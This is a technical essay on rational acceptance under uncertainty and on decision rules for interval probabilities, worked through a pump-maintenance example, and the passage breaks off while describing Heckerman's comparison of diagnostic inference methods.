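Cheeseman suggested treating statements with probabilities close to 0 or 1 as if they were certain, but Kyburg had shown in 1961 that this can't work in general. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and a system accepts any statement with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the system accepts, for each one, that it will lose. If the system can combine accepted statements, it must accept that every ticket will lose, although it also accepts that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. At a threshold of 0.9999, any lottery with more than 10,000 tickets is large enough.

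The philosopher David Makinson described a relative of this puzzle, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author has checked the 1,000 statements in a reference book so carefully that each has a 0.995 probability of being true. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.99, the author accepts all of them. But if the errors are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are correct is $0.995^{1000}$, which is less than 0.007. The author should therefore also accept that the book contains a mistake.

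A machine's database is more like the book in the preface paradox than the lottery in the lottery paradox, and so is a set of measurements. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, a paper from the 1990s, notes that we can be sure that each measurement is within three standard deviations of the truth, and equally sure that among a thousand or so at least one is not. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, being equally sure takes about 2,200 measurements, since the probability with a thousand is 0.93. The argument still holds with the larger number, and often nobody can say which measurement to throw out.

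Three principles cannot all hold:

- *High probability*: accept any statement whose probability is above some fixed level short of 1.
- *Closure under conjunction*: if you accept A and accept B, accept "A and B".
- *Consistency*: never accept a contradiction.

| Position | Principle given up | What it accepts about the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg | Closure under conjunction | Each ticket loses, and some ticket wins |
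| Jeffrey | High probability | Nothing uncertain |
| Levi, Leitgeb, Lin and Kelly | High probability, with one fixed level for all cases | Nothing about single tickets, if the question is which one wins |
| Some logics that tolerate contradictions | Consistency | Every ticket loses, and one wins |

Several philosophers tried to keep a high-probability test and add a condition that blocks the paradox. Keith Lehrer required a statement to be more probable than any rival. Kyburg answered with a lottery in which each ticket has a slightly better chance than the one before. Lehrer's rule lets us accept that the first ticket loses, then the second, and so on, until we accept that the last ticket wins, though its chance is barely above one in a thousand. John Pollock attributed the paradox to the fact that one ticket's losing makes the others more likely to win. But Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld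 found that the tickets in many state and provincial lotteries are independent, and the paradox arises there too.

Choh Man Teng proposed accepting whatever is probable given what the system has already accepted. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, the system accepts that ticket 1 loses, then that ticket 2 loses given that ticket 1 did, and continues until 100 tickets are left and the probability that the next one loses no longer exceeds 0.99. By then it has ruled out 900 tickets, and the probability that all of them lose is 0.1. Which 900 it rules out depends on where it started.

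### Conjunctions that must earn acceptance

Kyburg preferred to give up closure. His system accepts whatever follows from a single accepted statement, but it accepts a conclusion from several premises only if their conjunction is probable enough. In the lottery, it accepts that tickets 1 to 9 all lose, which has probability 0.991, but not that tickets 1 to 10 all lose.

When each of *k* statements has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, their conjunction has a probability of at least

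$$1 - k\varepsilon$$

whether or not they are independent. At a level of 0.99, then, any 100 accepted statements can all be true together, and a contradiction needs more than 100 premises. Independence helps very little. Two hypotheses that a scientist has rejected at the 1 per cent level are both false with a confidence of 0.98 by the general bound and 0.9801 if the tests are independent. Kyburg admitted that his accepted statements could not always all be true. He thought this a mild defect, shared by any large database, so long as the system never accepts a single statement that contradicts itself.

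One objection is that long arguments require a lot of computation. Ten premises with probability 0.995 each guarantee a probability of only 0.95 for their conclusion, so a system with an acceptance level of 0.99 must return to the evidence and calculate the probability of the conjunction, which is the work that acceptance was supposed to avoid.

A second problem arises when a decision depends on many accepted statements at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, each with a 0.999 probability of lasting the month, and its system accepts that each pump will last. A manager who relied on these statements would keep no spares, yet if the failures are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one pump will fail. Kyburg's system gives the right answer to a question about the whole fleet, but it does not warn someone who asks about the pumps one at a time.

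*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* raises a third worry, that a system without closure may depend on how its users phrased things. This is true of a program that only counts premises, because splitting one premise into two lowers its bound. It isn't true of Kyburg's definition, under which the probability of "A and B" is the same however anyone entered it. But as before, the system has to compute that probability. In *When adjunction fails*, Teng looks for conditions under which a system can safely restore a restricted rule for joining statements, which would save some of the computation.

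### Setting the level from the stakes

Any fixed probability level for accepting a statement looks arbitrary, so Kyburg tied the level to what is at risk. He imagined two people who can't make a bet more lopsided than 99 to 1. If one of them, Sam, gives a statement a probability of 0.995, staking $1 against it to win $99 has an expected loss of 50 cents. He refuses the bet, just as he would if he were certain the statement was true. He would make the same choice at 0.995 as at 1 on every bet open to him, so 0.99 counts as practical certainty. If the odds never exceed 3 to 1, the level can be as low as 0.75.

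The acceptance level also limits what a system may do with the probabilities it derives. Suppose it has accepted, at 0.99, that a coin lands heads between 48 and 52 per cent of the time. Twelve heads in a row then has a probability of at most 0.0004, so risking $1,000 to win $1 by betting against it looks attractive. But the system has ignored the 1 per cent chance that the coin is outside the range. If coins outside the range would produce twelve heads one time in ten, they add 0.001 to the probability, which makes the bet a bad one. Kyburg advised against betting at such odds on the strength of a conclusion accepted at 0.99.

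Stakes can change halfway through a plan. Suppose a backup pump has a 0.995 probability of starting, based on its records. A test costs 1 unit and a failed start would cost 50, so skipping the test is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.98. The engineer therefore takes it for granted that the pump will start, skips the test and schedules the day's work. At noon a delivery arrives that raises the cost of a failed start to 10,000. Skipping the test now has an expected cost of 50, and would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 0.9999.

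Kyburg's system can handle this if somebody notices the new stakes, because the evidential corpus still holds the start-up records and the system can check the statement again at the higher level. It must also recheck whatever it inferred from the statement, such as when the work will finish. Under Kyburg's square-root rule, the standard for evidence rises to 0.99995, which the records themselves may not meet.

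Raising the acceptance level for the whole plan would also affect decisions that were clear at the lower level. At 0.95, the failure rate for pumps with the warning sign is between 0.10 and 0.34, so leaving one running has an expected cost of at most 34, and a service priced at 40 is not worth buying. At 0.9999, the range widens to about 0.04 to 0.48, and it is no longer clear whether to buy the service, even though nothing about the pump has changed. It seems the level should be set for each decision rather than for the whole system, but then the system could accept a statement as fact at one step of a plan and treat it as uncertain at the next.

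Some philosophers think instead that the stakes affect belief by changing the degree of confidence. Gao discusses this kind of view in *Credal sensitivism*. In one version, belief requires complete confidence, and in the other the threshold is lower. Kyburg's proposal fits neither version, because in his system the stakes change the acceptance level but not the probability. If the stakes changed the probability, two systems with the same records but different things to lose would disagree about the backup pump, and his probabilities would no longer be objective.

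Anyone who knows the probability and the stakes can compute the expected cost directly, so the level adds nothing to a single decision. The two methods agree about the backup pump both before and after noon. The level is useful when a whole class of decisions has modest stakes, because the system can then skip the calculation.

### Acceptance as the answer to a question

Levi, Leitgeb, and Lin and Kelly keep accepted conclusions consistent and closed under logical consequence by making acceptance depend on a list of possible answers. Suppose the warning sign has three possible causes, with probabilities of 0.62 for a worn bearing, 0.19 for a cracked shaft and 0.19 for a loose mounting.

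Levi treated accepting an answer as a choice that weighs the risk of error against the value of the information gained. In the simplest version of his 1967 rule, with *n* equally informative answers, the system rejects any answer whose probability is below $q/n$. The parameter *q* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value is more cautious. With three answers, a *q* of 0.6 gives a cutoff of 0.2, and the system accepts that the bearing is worn. If *q* is 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.17 and it accepts nothing. In a fair lottery every ticket has a probability of $1/n$, so the rule never rejects any ticket.

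For Levi, an accepted answer becomes certain and the system reasons from it as evidence. A value of 0.62 is weak support for treating an answer as certain, so an engineer would want a much smaller *q*. Kyburg objected that nobody can foresee the long-run consequences of accepting a statement that will serve as a premise in later decisions.

Lin and Kelly defend a rule that Levi had also stated. It divides each answer's probability by that of the most probable answer and rejects the answer if the ratio is below a cutoff. The shaft and the mounting each have a ratio of 0.31, so a cutoff of 0.35 rejects both. In a fair lottery every ratio is 1, so the rule rejects no answer.

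They also found that, even without a lottery, a fixed level can make a system withdraw a conclusion when it learns something it already accepted. At a level of 0.8, a system with closure accepts that the shaft is not cracked (0.81) and that the mounting is not loose (0.81), and therefore that the bearing is worn. An inspector then confirms that the shaft is not cracked. The probability of a loose mounting rises to 0.23, "the mounting is not loose" drops to 0.77, and the system withdraws its conclusion about the bearing. Under the ratio rule the conclusion stands, because removing one answer doesn't change the ratios among the rest.

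The ratio rule can accept a statement that is probably false. If one answer has a probability of 0.30 and seventy others have 0.01 each, the rule accepts the first. Lin and Kelly's account reduces the harm because the accepted statements summarize the probabilities and the system does not condition on them. An engineer would still compute expected losses from the original probabilities.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory holds that a rational belief is one whose probability would stay high (above one half, in the basic version) given any new evidence consistent with it. When the possible answers are listed, a group of them passes if its least probable member is more probable than all the answers outside the group combined. "Worn bearing" passes because its probability is 0.62 and the other answers total 0.38. "Ticket 1 loses" fails because its probability would drop to 0.5 if we learned that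 the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

In *Probability of Guilt*, Günther (2025) applies the theory to courts, arguing that they should find a defendant guilty if and only if it is rational in this sense to believe that he is. In a familiar puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners took part in a riot and nothing else is known about any of them. A court that convicted whenever the probability of guilt was at least 0.95 would convict all 100. The stability requirement prevents this, because the probability of a defendant's guilt would fall to one half if the court learned that the innocent man was either him or his neighbour.

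Under all three theories, what a system accepts depends on how someone draws up the list. If engineers divide "worn bearing" into four kinds of wear with a probability of 0.155 each, none of the rules still accepts that the bearing is worn, at the settings used here. But if the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, all three accept that it will lose. A system that asks this about each ticket in turn ends up with the same 1,000 statements as Kyburg's, and avoids contradiction only if it never combines answers to different questions, which is itself a restriction on conjunction. Lin and Kelly prove that their rules can't keep their advantages without this dependence on the list, and think the advantages justify it.

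### What a machine gains, and the errors it inherits

A system that accepts conclusions can leave the supporting data out of its calculations and do less arithmetic. Kyburg noted that a Bayesian who conditions on *k* uncertain items must sum $2^k$ terms, which is over a million for 20 items. That is the worst case, and a network in which few items interact needs far fewer steps. Plain statements are also easier to give as reasons. For example, another engineer can check and dispute the statement "The bearing is worn, so we replaced it."

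The drawback of accepting uncertain conclusions as knowledge is that the system no longer records how doubtful they were. In Kyburg's example, a Frisbee team believes that short, heavy people are rarely athletic, and measures John's height and weight to decide whether to invite him. Suppose the chance that he is unathletic is 0.95 if he is short and heavy and 0.30 otherwise, and that the measurements give a probability of 0.9 that he is short and 0.9 that he is heavy. If the errors are independent, the probability that he is unathletic is 0.83, but a system that has accepted both conclusions calculates 0.95. If the measurements instead give probabilities of 0.995, the correct figure is 0.94, and accepting the conclusions makes almost no difference.

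A program can make mistakes if it stores conclusions without their probabilities. In the earlier pump network, a grinding noise gave a probability of 0.73 that the bearing was worn and 0.53 that the pump would fail. If a program saves the note "bearing worn" and later treats it as a fact, the probability of failure becomes 0.72, and the program would pay 60 for a service worth 53. If it instead counts the note as a second, independent sign as strong as the noise, the probability of wear rises to 0.96, though nobody has examined the pump again. Agents built on language models often save notes in plain sentences for later sessions, so they can make both mistakes unless their designers store the source and probability with each note.

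A compromise is to keep an error bound with every conclusion, as in the logic described in *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013). In a lottery with a million entrants, each statement that a given person won't win has a small error ε, and the conclusion that nobody wins has an error of up to a million times ε. The lottery paradox appears only if the program discards the bounds. Summing the bounds takes little computation, but in long arguments they soon become too loose to be useful.

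### Evidence that would decide the matter

Kyburg asked for real cases, "not merely realistic" ones, in which acceptance saves significant computing or improves performance. He wanted them complicated enough that nobody can see the answer in advance, but simple enough to run on a purely probabilistic system for comparison. Such a test would have to change the stakes partway through and include decisions that rest on many accepted statements at once, because acceptance is most likely to go wrong under those conditions. It would also need to count the Bayesian system's computing time and the effort of supplying its priors.

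Either result would apply only to machines of a particular size and speed. Faster Bayesian software has already increased the problem size at which acceptance becomes worthwhile. Experiments can't settle whether it is irrational to hold beliefs that can't all be true, and Kyburg's critics and defenders would probably still disagree about that after seeing the timings.

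## Choosing an action when probabilities are intervals

With a point probability, each action has one expected cost, and the engineer can always choose the lowest, or either action if two are equal. With an interval probability, each action has a range of expected costs, and ranges can overlap. At the 95 per cent level the pump's probability of failure is [0.10, 0.34], so leaving it running has an expected cost between 10 and 34 units. A service at 40 is therefore too expensive, and one at 5 is worth buying. The prices of 25 and 15 both fall inside the range, so comparing expected costs is not enough to decide whether to buy the service at either price.

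Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, first presented in 1985, observed that equal expected utilities are supposed to express indifference, while overlapping ranges of expected utility often express ignorance. Decision theorists have proposed two families of rules for choosing when ranges overlap. Rules in the first family only eliminate actions that are clearly worse than another action, while rules in the second always select an action.

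### Striking out the worse actions

The crudest test is *interval dominance*, which removes an action if its lowest expected loss is higher than the highest expected loss of some other action. When servicing the pump has a loss of 15 and the interval is [0.10, 0.34], the test removes nothing. With the same evidence but an acceptance level of 0.50, the interval shrinks to about [0.16, 0.25]. Leaving the pump then has an expected loss of at least 16, so the test removes that action and the engineer should service the pump.

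Kyburg proposed a finer comparison in 1986. One action beats another if its expected utility is higher "for every possible frequency distribution" that the system allows. Suppose a lubricant costs 2 units and halves the chance of failure. Using it has an expected cost between 7 and 19, which overlaps with the 10 to 34 for doing nothing, so interval dominance can't decide between them. But the lubricant is cheaper at every failure rate above 0.04, and every rate in the interval is higher than that. Kyburg's comparison therefore rules out doing nothing. Walley developed the same idea under the name *maximality*.

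Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, allows an action only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the credal set. If the service costs 25, leaving the pump is best at failure rates below 0.25 and servicing it is best above that, so the rule allows both.

When there are only two actions, Levi's rule and Kyburg's comparison agree, ties aside. They separate when there are more. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, a survey that first appeared in 2007, worked through six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70:

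| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Which tests remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | all three |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | maximality and E-admissibility |

Bet 6 would beat bet 1 only if heads had a probability above 0.75. Kyburg's comparison keeps bet 5 because no other single bet does better across the whole range of probabilities. But at every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected gain of at least 2.40, so nobody with a point probability in that range would choose bet 5. Levi took this as a reason to exclude it, but someone who values a sure 2.35 may not be persuaded. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues also found that when a credal set leaves out its own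 boundary, comparing actions two at a time can fail to pick out the actions that are best under a member of the set.

When evidence shrinks the credal set, each of the three tests leaves the same actions or fewer, though many may still remain.

### Rules that always choose

*Maximin* picks the action whose worst expected utility is highest, which for the pump means the lowest worst expected cost. A service priced at 25 costs that much whatever the failure rate, while leaving the pump has an expected cost of up to 34, so maximin chooses the service. The rule gives an answer even when nothing is known about the probability. For a new model of pump with no records and an interval of [0, 1], it would choose the service at any price up to 100.

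*Minimax regret* looks instead at how much worse an action could be than the best action available at the same failure rate:

| Service at 25 | Failure rate 0.10 | Failure rate 0.34 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of leaving | 10 | 34 | – |
| Expected cost of servicing | 25 | 25 | – |
| Regret of leaving | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Regret of servicing | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Under minimax regret, the engineer should therefore leave the pump alone, which is the opposite of the choice under maximin. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. With two actions and one uncertain event, minimax regret gives the same choice as using the midpoint of the interval, here 0.22, as the event's probability.

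That shortcut fails once there is a third action, and the rule's choice can then depend on an option that is rejected. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 36 and pays 160 if the pump fails. Buying the policy without servicing the pump has an expected cost of 30 at a failure rate of 0.10 and 15.6 at 0.34. The largest regret of leaving the pump alone rises to 18.4, while that of servicing it stays at 15 and that of buying the policy is 20. The engineer rejects the policy, but adding it has switched the choice from leaving the pump alone to servicing it. Most people find this odd. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a choice meant to be robust inherently depends on its context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

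The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two ends of the range with a weight *w* on the worse one. Leaving the pump then scores

$$34w + 10(1-w) = 10 + 24w$$

and the engineer should buy the service at 25 if *w* is above about 0.63, or at 15 if it is above about 0.21. The weight measures pessimism, and nothing in the records supplies it.

Levi combined the two families by applying E-admissibility first, then a second test, such as maximin, to the remaining actions. In the coin example, this selects bet 3, whose worst expected gain is 2.28, whereas maximin alone selects bet 5. Loui and his co-authors doubted that a program could be told which second test to use. Maximin and minimax regret each suit only some situations, and Loui and his co-authors knew of no successful attempt to specify which.

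### Moving the level of caution

They proposed changing the interval instead of the rule. A system should keep a sequence of bodies of knowledge, ordered by how prone each is to error. The most cautious contain few accepted statements and give wide intervals. Later ones contain more statements, are more likely to include errors, and usually give narrower intervals. For each decision, the system starts with the most cautious body and moves along the sequence until interval dominance leaves one action. It uses the narrower interval only for that decision and keeps the whole sequence in memory.

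The paper answers a fair complaint, which it credits to the psychologist Lola Lopes, that the width of any interval is arbitrary. Someone who uses [0.10, 0.34] has already accepted a 5 per cent risk of error to avoid the useless interval [0, 1]. If [0.10, 0.34] is also useless, and a little more risk is tolerable, there seems to be no reason not to use a narrower interval.

In the paper's example, an agent has found a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if it is good and −30 if it is not. Going without is worth −10 if the agent later gets hungry and 0 otherwise. All four earlier berries were good, and the agent got hungry on 3 of 14 earlier trips. At 99 per cent confidence, Loui and colleagues put the chance of a good berry at [0.35, 1], and the ranges of value for the two actions overlap. Choosing by the midpoints at this level would mean going without. At 75 per cent, they put the chance of a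 good berry at [0.75, 1] and the chance of hunger at [0.15, 0.30]. Eating is then worth at least 0 and going without at most −1.5, so the agent eats. But the printed intervals are too narrow. With four successes in four trials, the exact 75 per cent interval starts at about 0.59, and the ranges of value still overlap. The example therefore illustrates the method but doesn't settle whether the agent should eat.

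For the pump, the confidence level has to fall a long way before the search finds a dominant action. At a price of 15, servicing dominates once the level drops to about 58 per cent. At 25, leaving the pump dominates at about 47 per cent. Both answers match what the engineer would do with the recorded rate of 0.20, because the intervals narrow towards that rate as the level falls. But the method also uses the odds to limit the tolerable risk of error. Paying 15 to save 100 is a bet at 85 to 15, so conclusions with more than a 15 per cent risk of error should not guide it. At 25 the limit is 25 per cent. Both searches would have to exceed these limits to reach an answer, so "no decision is mandated". Only more records would help. With 100 failures among 500 pumps, the 95 per cent interval is about [0.17, 0.24], which is narrow enough to decide the matter at either price.

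Successive intervals need not lie inside one another, so an agent can act on conflicting probabilities for the same proposition. Suppose a berry looks good, which gives it a probability of [0.6, 0.8] of being good, and that a less cautious body of knowledge also accepts that the light is misleading, which lowers this to [0.3, 0.4]. An agent who isn't hungry can't decide whether to eat the berry using the first interval, so it moves to the second and refuses. But if offered an even-money bet that the same berry is good, it can decide using the first interval, and it takes the bet. The paper accepts this on the ground that an agent facing both choices at once would use consistent odds for them.

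Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, also orders sets of probability functions, but his sets are nested and the choice of set depends on the stakes. More important decisions call for larger sets, which represent only the opinions the agent holds with high confidence. His "cautiousness coefficient" is a function that assigns a set to each decision, and the agent can then apply any of the rules above to that set. Suppose the engineer uses maximin, with the 50 per cent interval for small decisions and the 95 per cent interval for large ones. If a service costs 30 and a failure costs 100, the service isn't worth buying, because the expected cost of leaving is at most 25. If both amounts are ten thousand times as large, the wider interval applies. The expected cost of leaving could then be 340,000, so a service at 300,000 is worth buying.

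An ordinary credal set cannot make an agent more cautious at higher stakes, because multiplying all the amounts by the same factor doesn't change its choices. Hill thinks such caution is reasonable. His agent knows that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and has seen two draws, one of them black. The agent may be willing to pay at most $1 million for a ticket worth $10 million if the next ball is black, but much more than 10 cents for a ticket worth $1. The price per dollar of prize then depends on how the purchases are grouped. Ten million $1 tickets on the same draw are equivalent to the large ticket, so an agent who buys them one at a time could end up with a gamble it would have refused as a single purchase.

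Unlike Loui's search, Hill's can end without settling which action to take. If the engineer uses Kyburg's comparison and the stakes select the wide interval, the comparison may not rule out either action.

### Elga's two bets

Elga used two bets on a statement H to argue that no rule for intervals can be satisfactory. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent that cares only about money knows that it will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that it will learn nothing relevant to H in between. Taking both bets gains $5 for certain.

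Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, and bet B has the opposite payoffs, so taking both gains $5 either way. An agent with a point probability for H refuses A only if that probability is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if it is at most 0.4, so it never refuses both. If the agent has the interval [0.10, 0.80] for H, its expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. When it judges the bets one at a time, E-admissibility and Kyburg's comparison permit it to refuse each, and maximin requires it to. It can therefore miss a sure $5 even if it knew in advance that both bets would be offered.

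Some rules avoid this problem. An agent that acts on the midpoint, 0.45, takes both bets, and so does one that uses minimax regret. Elga objects that the midpoint rule prices a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, although evidence too thin to fix a probability should also be too thin to fix a price. The same objection applies to minimax regret in choices between two actions. Midpoints also may not add up to 1, as probabilities must. If each of three exclusive outcomes has the interval [0, 0.5] and one of them must happen, the midpoints add up to only 0.75.

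Elga considered three ways to forbid an agent from refusing both bets while still letting it refuse either one. In the first, refusing A narrows the agent's interval to [0.60, 0.80], so it must then accept B. He objected that putting on a rain poncho would then make a person think rain probable, and putting on a suede jacket would make them think it improbable. Loui and colleagues had already rejected letting choices change probabilities in machines, whose probabilities should come from samples or experts and not from whatever decisions arise.

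The second way is for the agent to plan, resolving to take B when it refuses A. The third is to judge the sequence of choices, so that each refusal is permissible but refusing both is not. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, who is offered B either after refusing A or without having been offered A. Her opinion of H and the consequences of refusing B are the same in the two cases, and she cares only about money. He concludes that rationality cannot require different things of her.

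This is a strong point against an agent that reconsiders everything at each step. A program need not be like that. It can compare whole strategies at the start and then carry one out, as *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) does for decisions that branch over time. There are four strategies here:

| Strategy | Worst expected gain |
|---|---|
| Take both | $5 |
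| Take neither | $0 |
| Take A only | −$5 |
| Take B only | −$7.50 |

Taking both bets has a higher expected payoff than taking neither at every probability, so Kyburg's comparison rules out refusing both, and an agent using maximin takes both. Planning for the two bets together works only when the agent knows that both will be offered. *Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post that used the same two bets before Elga's paper appeared, concluded that permission to refuse each bet doesn't add up to permission to refuse both. It then raised the case where the agent does not know that the second bet will follow, which no plan could have covered.

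The last reply is that refusing both bets is not irrational. Levi accepted this consequence because he saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two separate choices. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and Seidenfeld added that cowards may be rational. Elga admitted he had no further argument against this reply and asked readers to picture the case vividly. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, a direct reply to Elga, calls his principle of sequential choice "putative". A system that refuses both bets loses the $5 whether or not refusing is irrational, and choosing a strategy in advance avoids the loss with little extra work when the choices are foreseeable.

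### Paying not to know

Seidenfeld's own results on sequences of choices count more against maximin than against E-admissibility. Suppose the informant will say whether a fair coin's result matches the truth value of an unknown statement X, which widens the interval for heads from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Before hearing the news, an agent using maximin will pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 on heads, for an expected gain of $10. Afterwards it refuses the ticket, because the worst case is a loss of $40. If the agent foresees this, it will pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the news, even though the news is free. E-admissibility still permits buying the ticket after the news.

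It also matters here whether the agent chooses step by step. *When Ignorance is Bliss* distinguishes a local minimax agent, which recalculates its worst case after each observation, from a global one, which picks a policy in advance. The global agent can adopt the policy "buy the ticket whatever I hear" and keep its $10. Seidenfeld took the discrepancy as evidence against the local strategy. *When Ignorance is Bliss* is less critical of the local strategy and leaves open whether it is better to ignore the information or plan globally.

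An agent with a credal set also has to decide how much information is worth. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, separates two quantities that analysts tend to run together. One is the range of ordinary values across the credal set. For the pump, suppose an infallible test would show whether it is going to fail. With the service at 25, the test is worth

$$\min(25,\ 100p) - 25p$$

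to someone who gives failure the probability *p*. This is 7.5 at 0.10, 16.5 at 0.34, and reaches its peak of 18.75 at 0.25. Iskandar proved that the lowest value of perfect information always lies at a corner of the credal set, as it does here, while the highest may lie inside. An analyst who checks only the corners can therefore miss the maximum. In his worked example the corners gave at most £349 and the true maximum was £514.

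The other quantity is the value to an agent that follows a particular rule, which can lie outside that range. Iskandar's case has two actions and two states. One action gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and the agent knows nothing about which state holds. For any single probability, knowing the state is worth at most 1. For a maximin agent it is worth 2, because it raises the guaranteed result from −1 to 1. If the agent may choose its action by tossing a fair coin, it can guarantee an expected result of 0 without information, and the value drops to 1.

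Iskandar's agent chooses a whole policy before the information arrives and may choose to ignore it, so free information never has a negative value. The analyst still has to specify a decision rule before calculating what a study is worth. Rules such as E-admissibility, which return a list of acceptable actions, don't determine that value until someone adds a way of choosing from the list.

### Decisions from prediction sets

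Machine learning has arrived at similar rules through conformal prediction, which produces sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that these sets don't give the probability of each answer, so the user can't compute an expected utility. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) showed that a risk-averse user who has only the set should take the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. The result holds when the permitted error rate is at most one half.

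*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains why a prediction set is all a user needs to maximize *value at risk*, the highest utility that an action can guarantee with a stated probability. The highest achievable value at risk equals the best worst-case utility over a suitably chosen prediction set.

The choice of action depends heavily on whether the engineer wants to minimise the worst loss within a prediction set or the average cost. A fifth of the pumps with the warning sign fail, so a prediction set with 95 per cent coverage has to contain both "fails" and "survives". The worst outcome of leaving the pump is then a loss of 100, and an engineer minimising the worst loss would buy the service at 99. At 75 per cent coverage, "survives" alone is enough, and the same engineer would leave the pump running even if a failure cost a million. Neither decision gives the lowest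 average cost.

A set of failure rates works better for that purpose than a set of outcomes. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) study recommendations that come with a *certificate*, an upper limit on the loss that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. One way to make a certificate is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the values in a confidence set, and report that loss. They proved that other methods are essentially unnecessary, because for any certified recommendation there is a confidence set with which this method does at least as well.

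At a service price of 40, the 95 per cent interval for the pump supports leaving it, with a certificate of 34. Andrews and Chen also bound the risk for a manager who follows such advice only when the certificate is no higher than the cost *C* of a safe alternative. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the certificate fails with probability at most α, the expected loss is at most

$$C + \alpha(1 - C)$$

For the pump, with 100 units as 1, that is $0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.43$, or 43 units. Kyburg's practical corpus also lets an engineer act as if the rate lay in the accepted range, and the formula adds 3 units for the chance that it doesn't. The paper applies the same method to choosing which language model should answer a query. In some cases a model with a lower estimated payoff but a more precise estimate had the better guarantee.

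None of these rules protects against a severe risk whose probability is well known. If exactly one pump in a thousand explodes, at a cost of 10,000, the expected cost of running a pump is 10. Because the probability is exact, maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all choose running the pump over an alternative that costs 25. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* makes this criticism and uses separate settings for how much weight to give the worst outcomes and how wide to make the credal set. A designer who wants caution about explosions should not get it by widening the interval.

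### When several actions remain

In 1986 Kyburg thought that, under some conditions, minimax, minimax regret and perhaps settling for a good enough result were natural candidates for making the final choice. He also allowed that removing dominated actions may be "as far as rationality alone takes us", with any further narrowing depending on the details of the problem. In a note to the longer version of the paper, he added that the whole approach might be wrong-headed and pointed to Loui's alternative. According to Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, he was willing to pick a rule on practical grounds such as computing speed. Their simulation, described in the next section, compares several rules.

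A program that advises people can give them the list of remaining options without choosing one. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a language model with several *adapters*, small trained add-ons that each assign probabilities to the candidate answers. The lowest and highest probabilities for each answer form an interval, and the model commits to one answer only if interval dominance removes all the others. Suppose three adapters give "worn bearing" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and give "cracked shaft" 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20. The model answers "worn bearing", with a confidence of 0.55. If the first adapter had given 0.45 and 0.50 instead, the model would present both answers. Interval dominance is the most conservative of the standard tests, but it needs only the two bounds for each answer, while maximality and E-admissibility need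 the full set of distributions. Adding adapters can only widen the intervals, so a model with more adapters commits less often.

A program that controls the pump has no such option. If it returns no decision, the pump keeps running. Minimax regret would choose that outcome with the service at 25, but both maximin and minimax regret would reject it at 15.

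## What controlled comparisons of the methods have found

As of 1985, Wise and Henrion had found no experiment comparing the methods. Within a few years several researchers ran such experiments, some with diagnostic programs and some with programs that placed bets. Philosophers have since run larger simulations.

### One expert and three formulas

Heckerman's group began comparing inference methods partly by accident. Pathfinder, their program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, at first used a method inspired by belief functions. They switched it to Bayes' rule without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) reports the formal test that followed.

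The test used three formulas with the same inputs, which were the prior probability of each of 51 diseases and the probability of each finding given each disease:

- *Simple Bayes* assumes that findings are independent among patients with the same disease.
- *Odds-likelihood updating*, a close relative of MYCIN's certainty factors, also assumes independence among patients who don't have the disease. Its results don't sum to 1, so the program rescales them.
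- *Naive Dempster–Shafer* takes the probability of a disease given one finding as a mass on that disease, and combines the masses by Dempster's rule.

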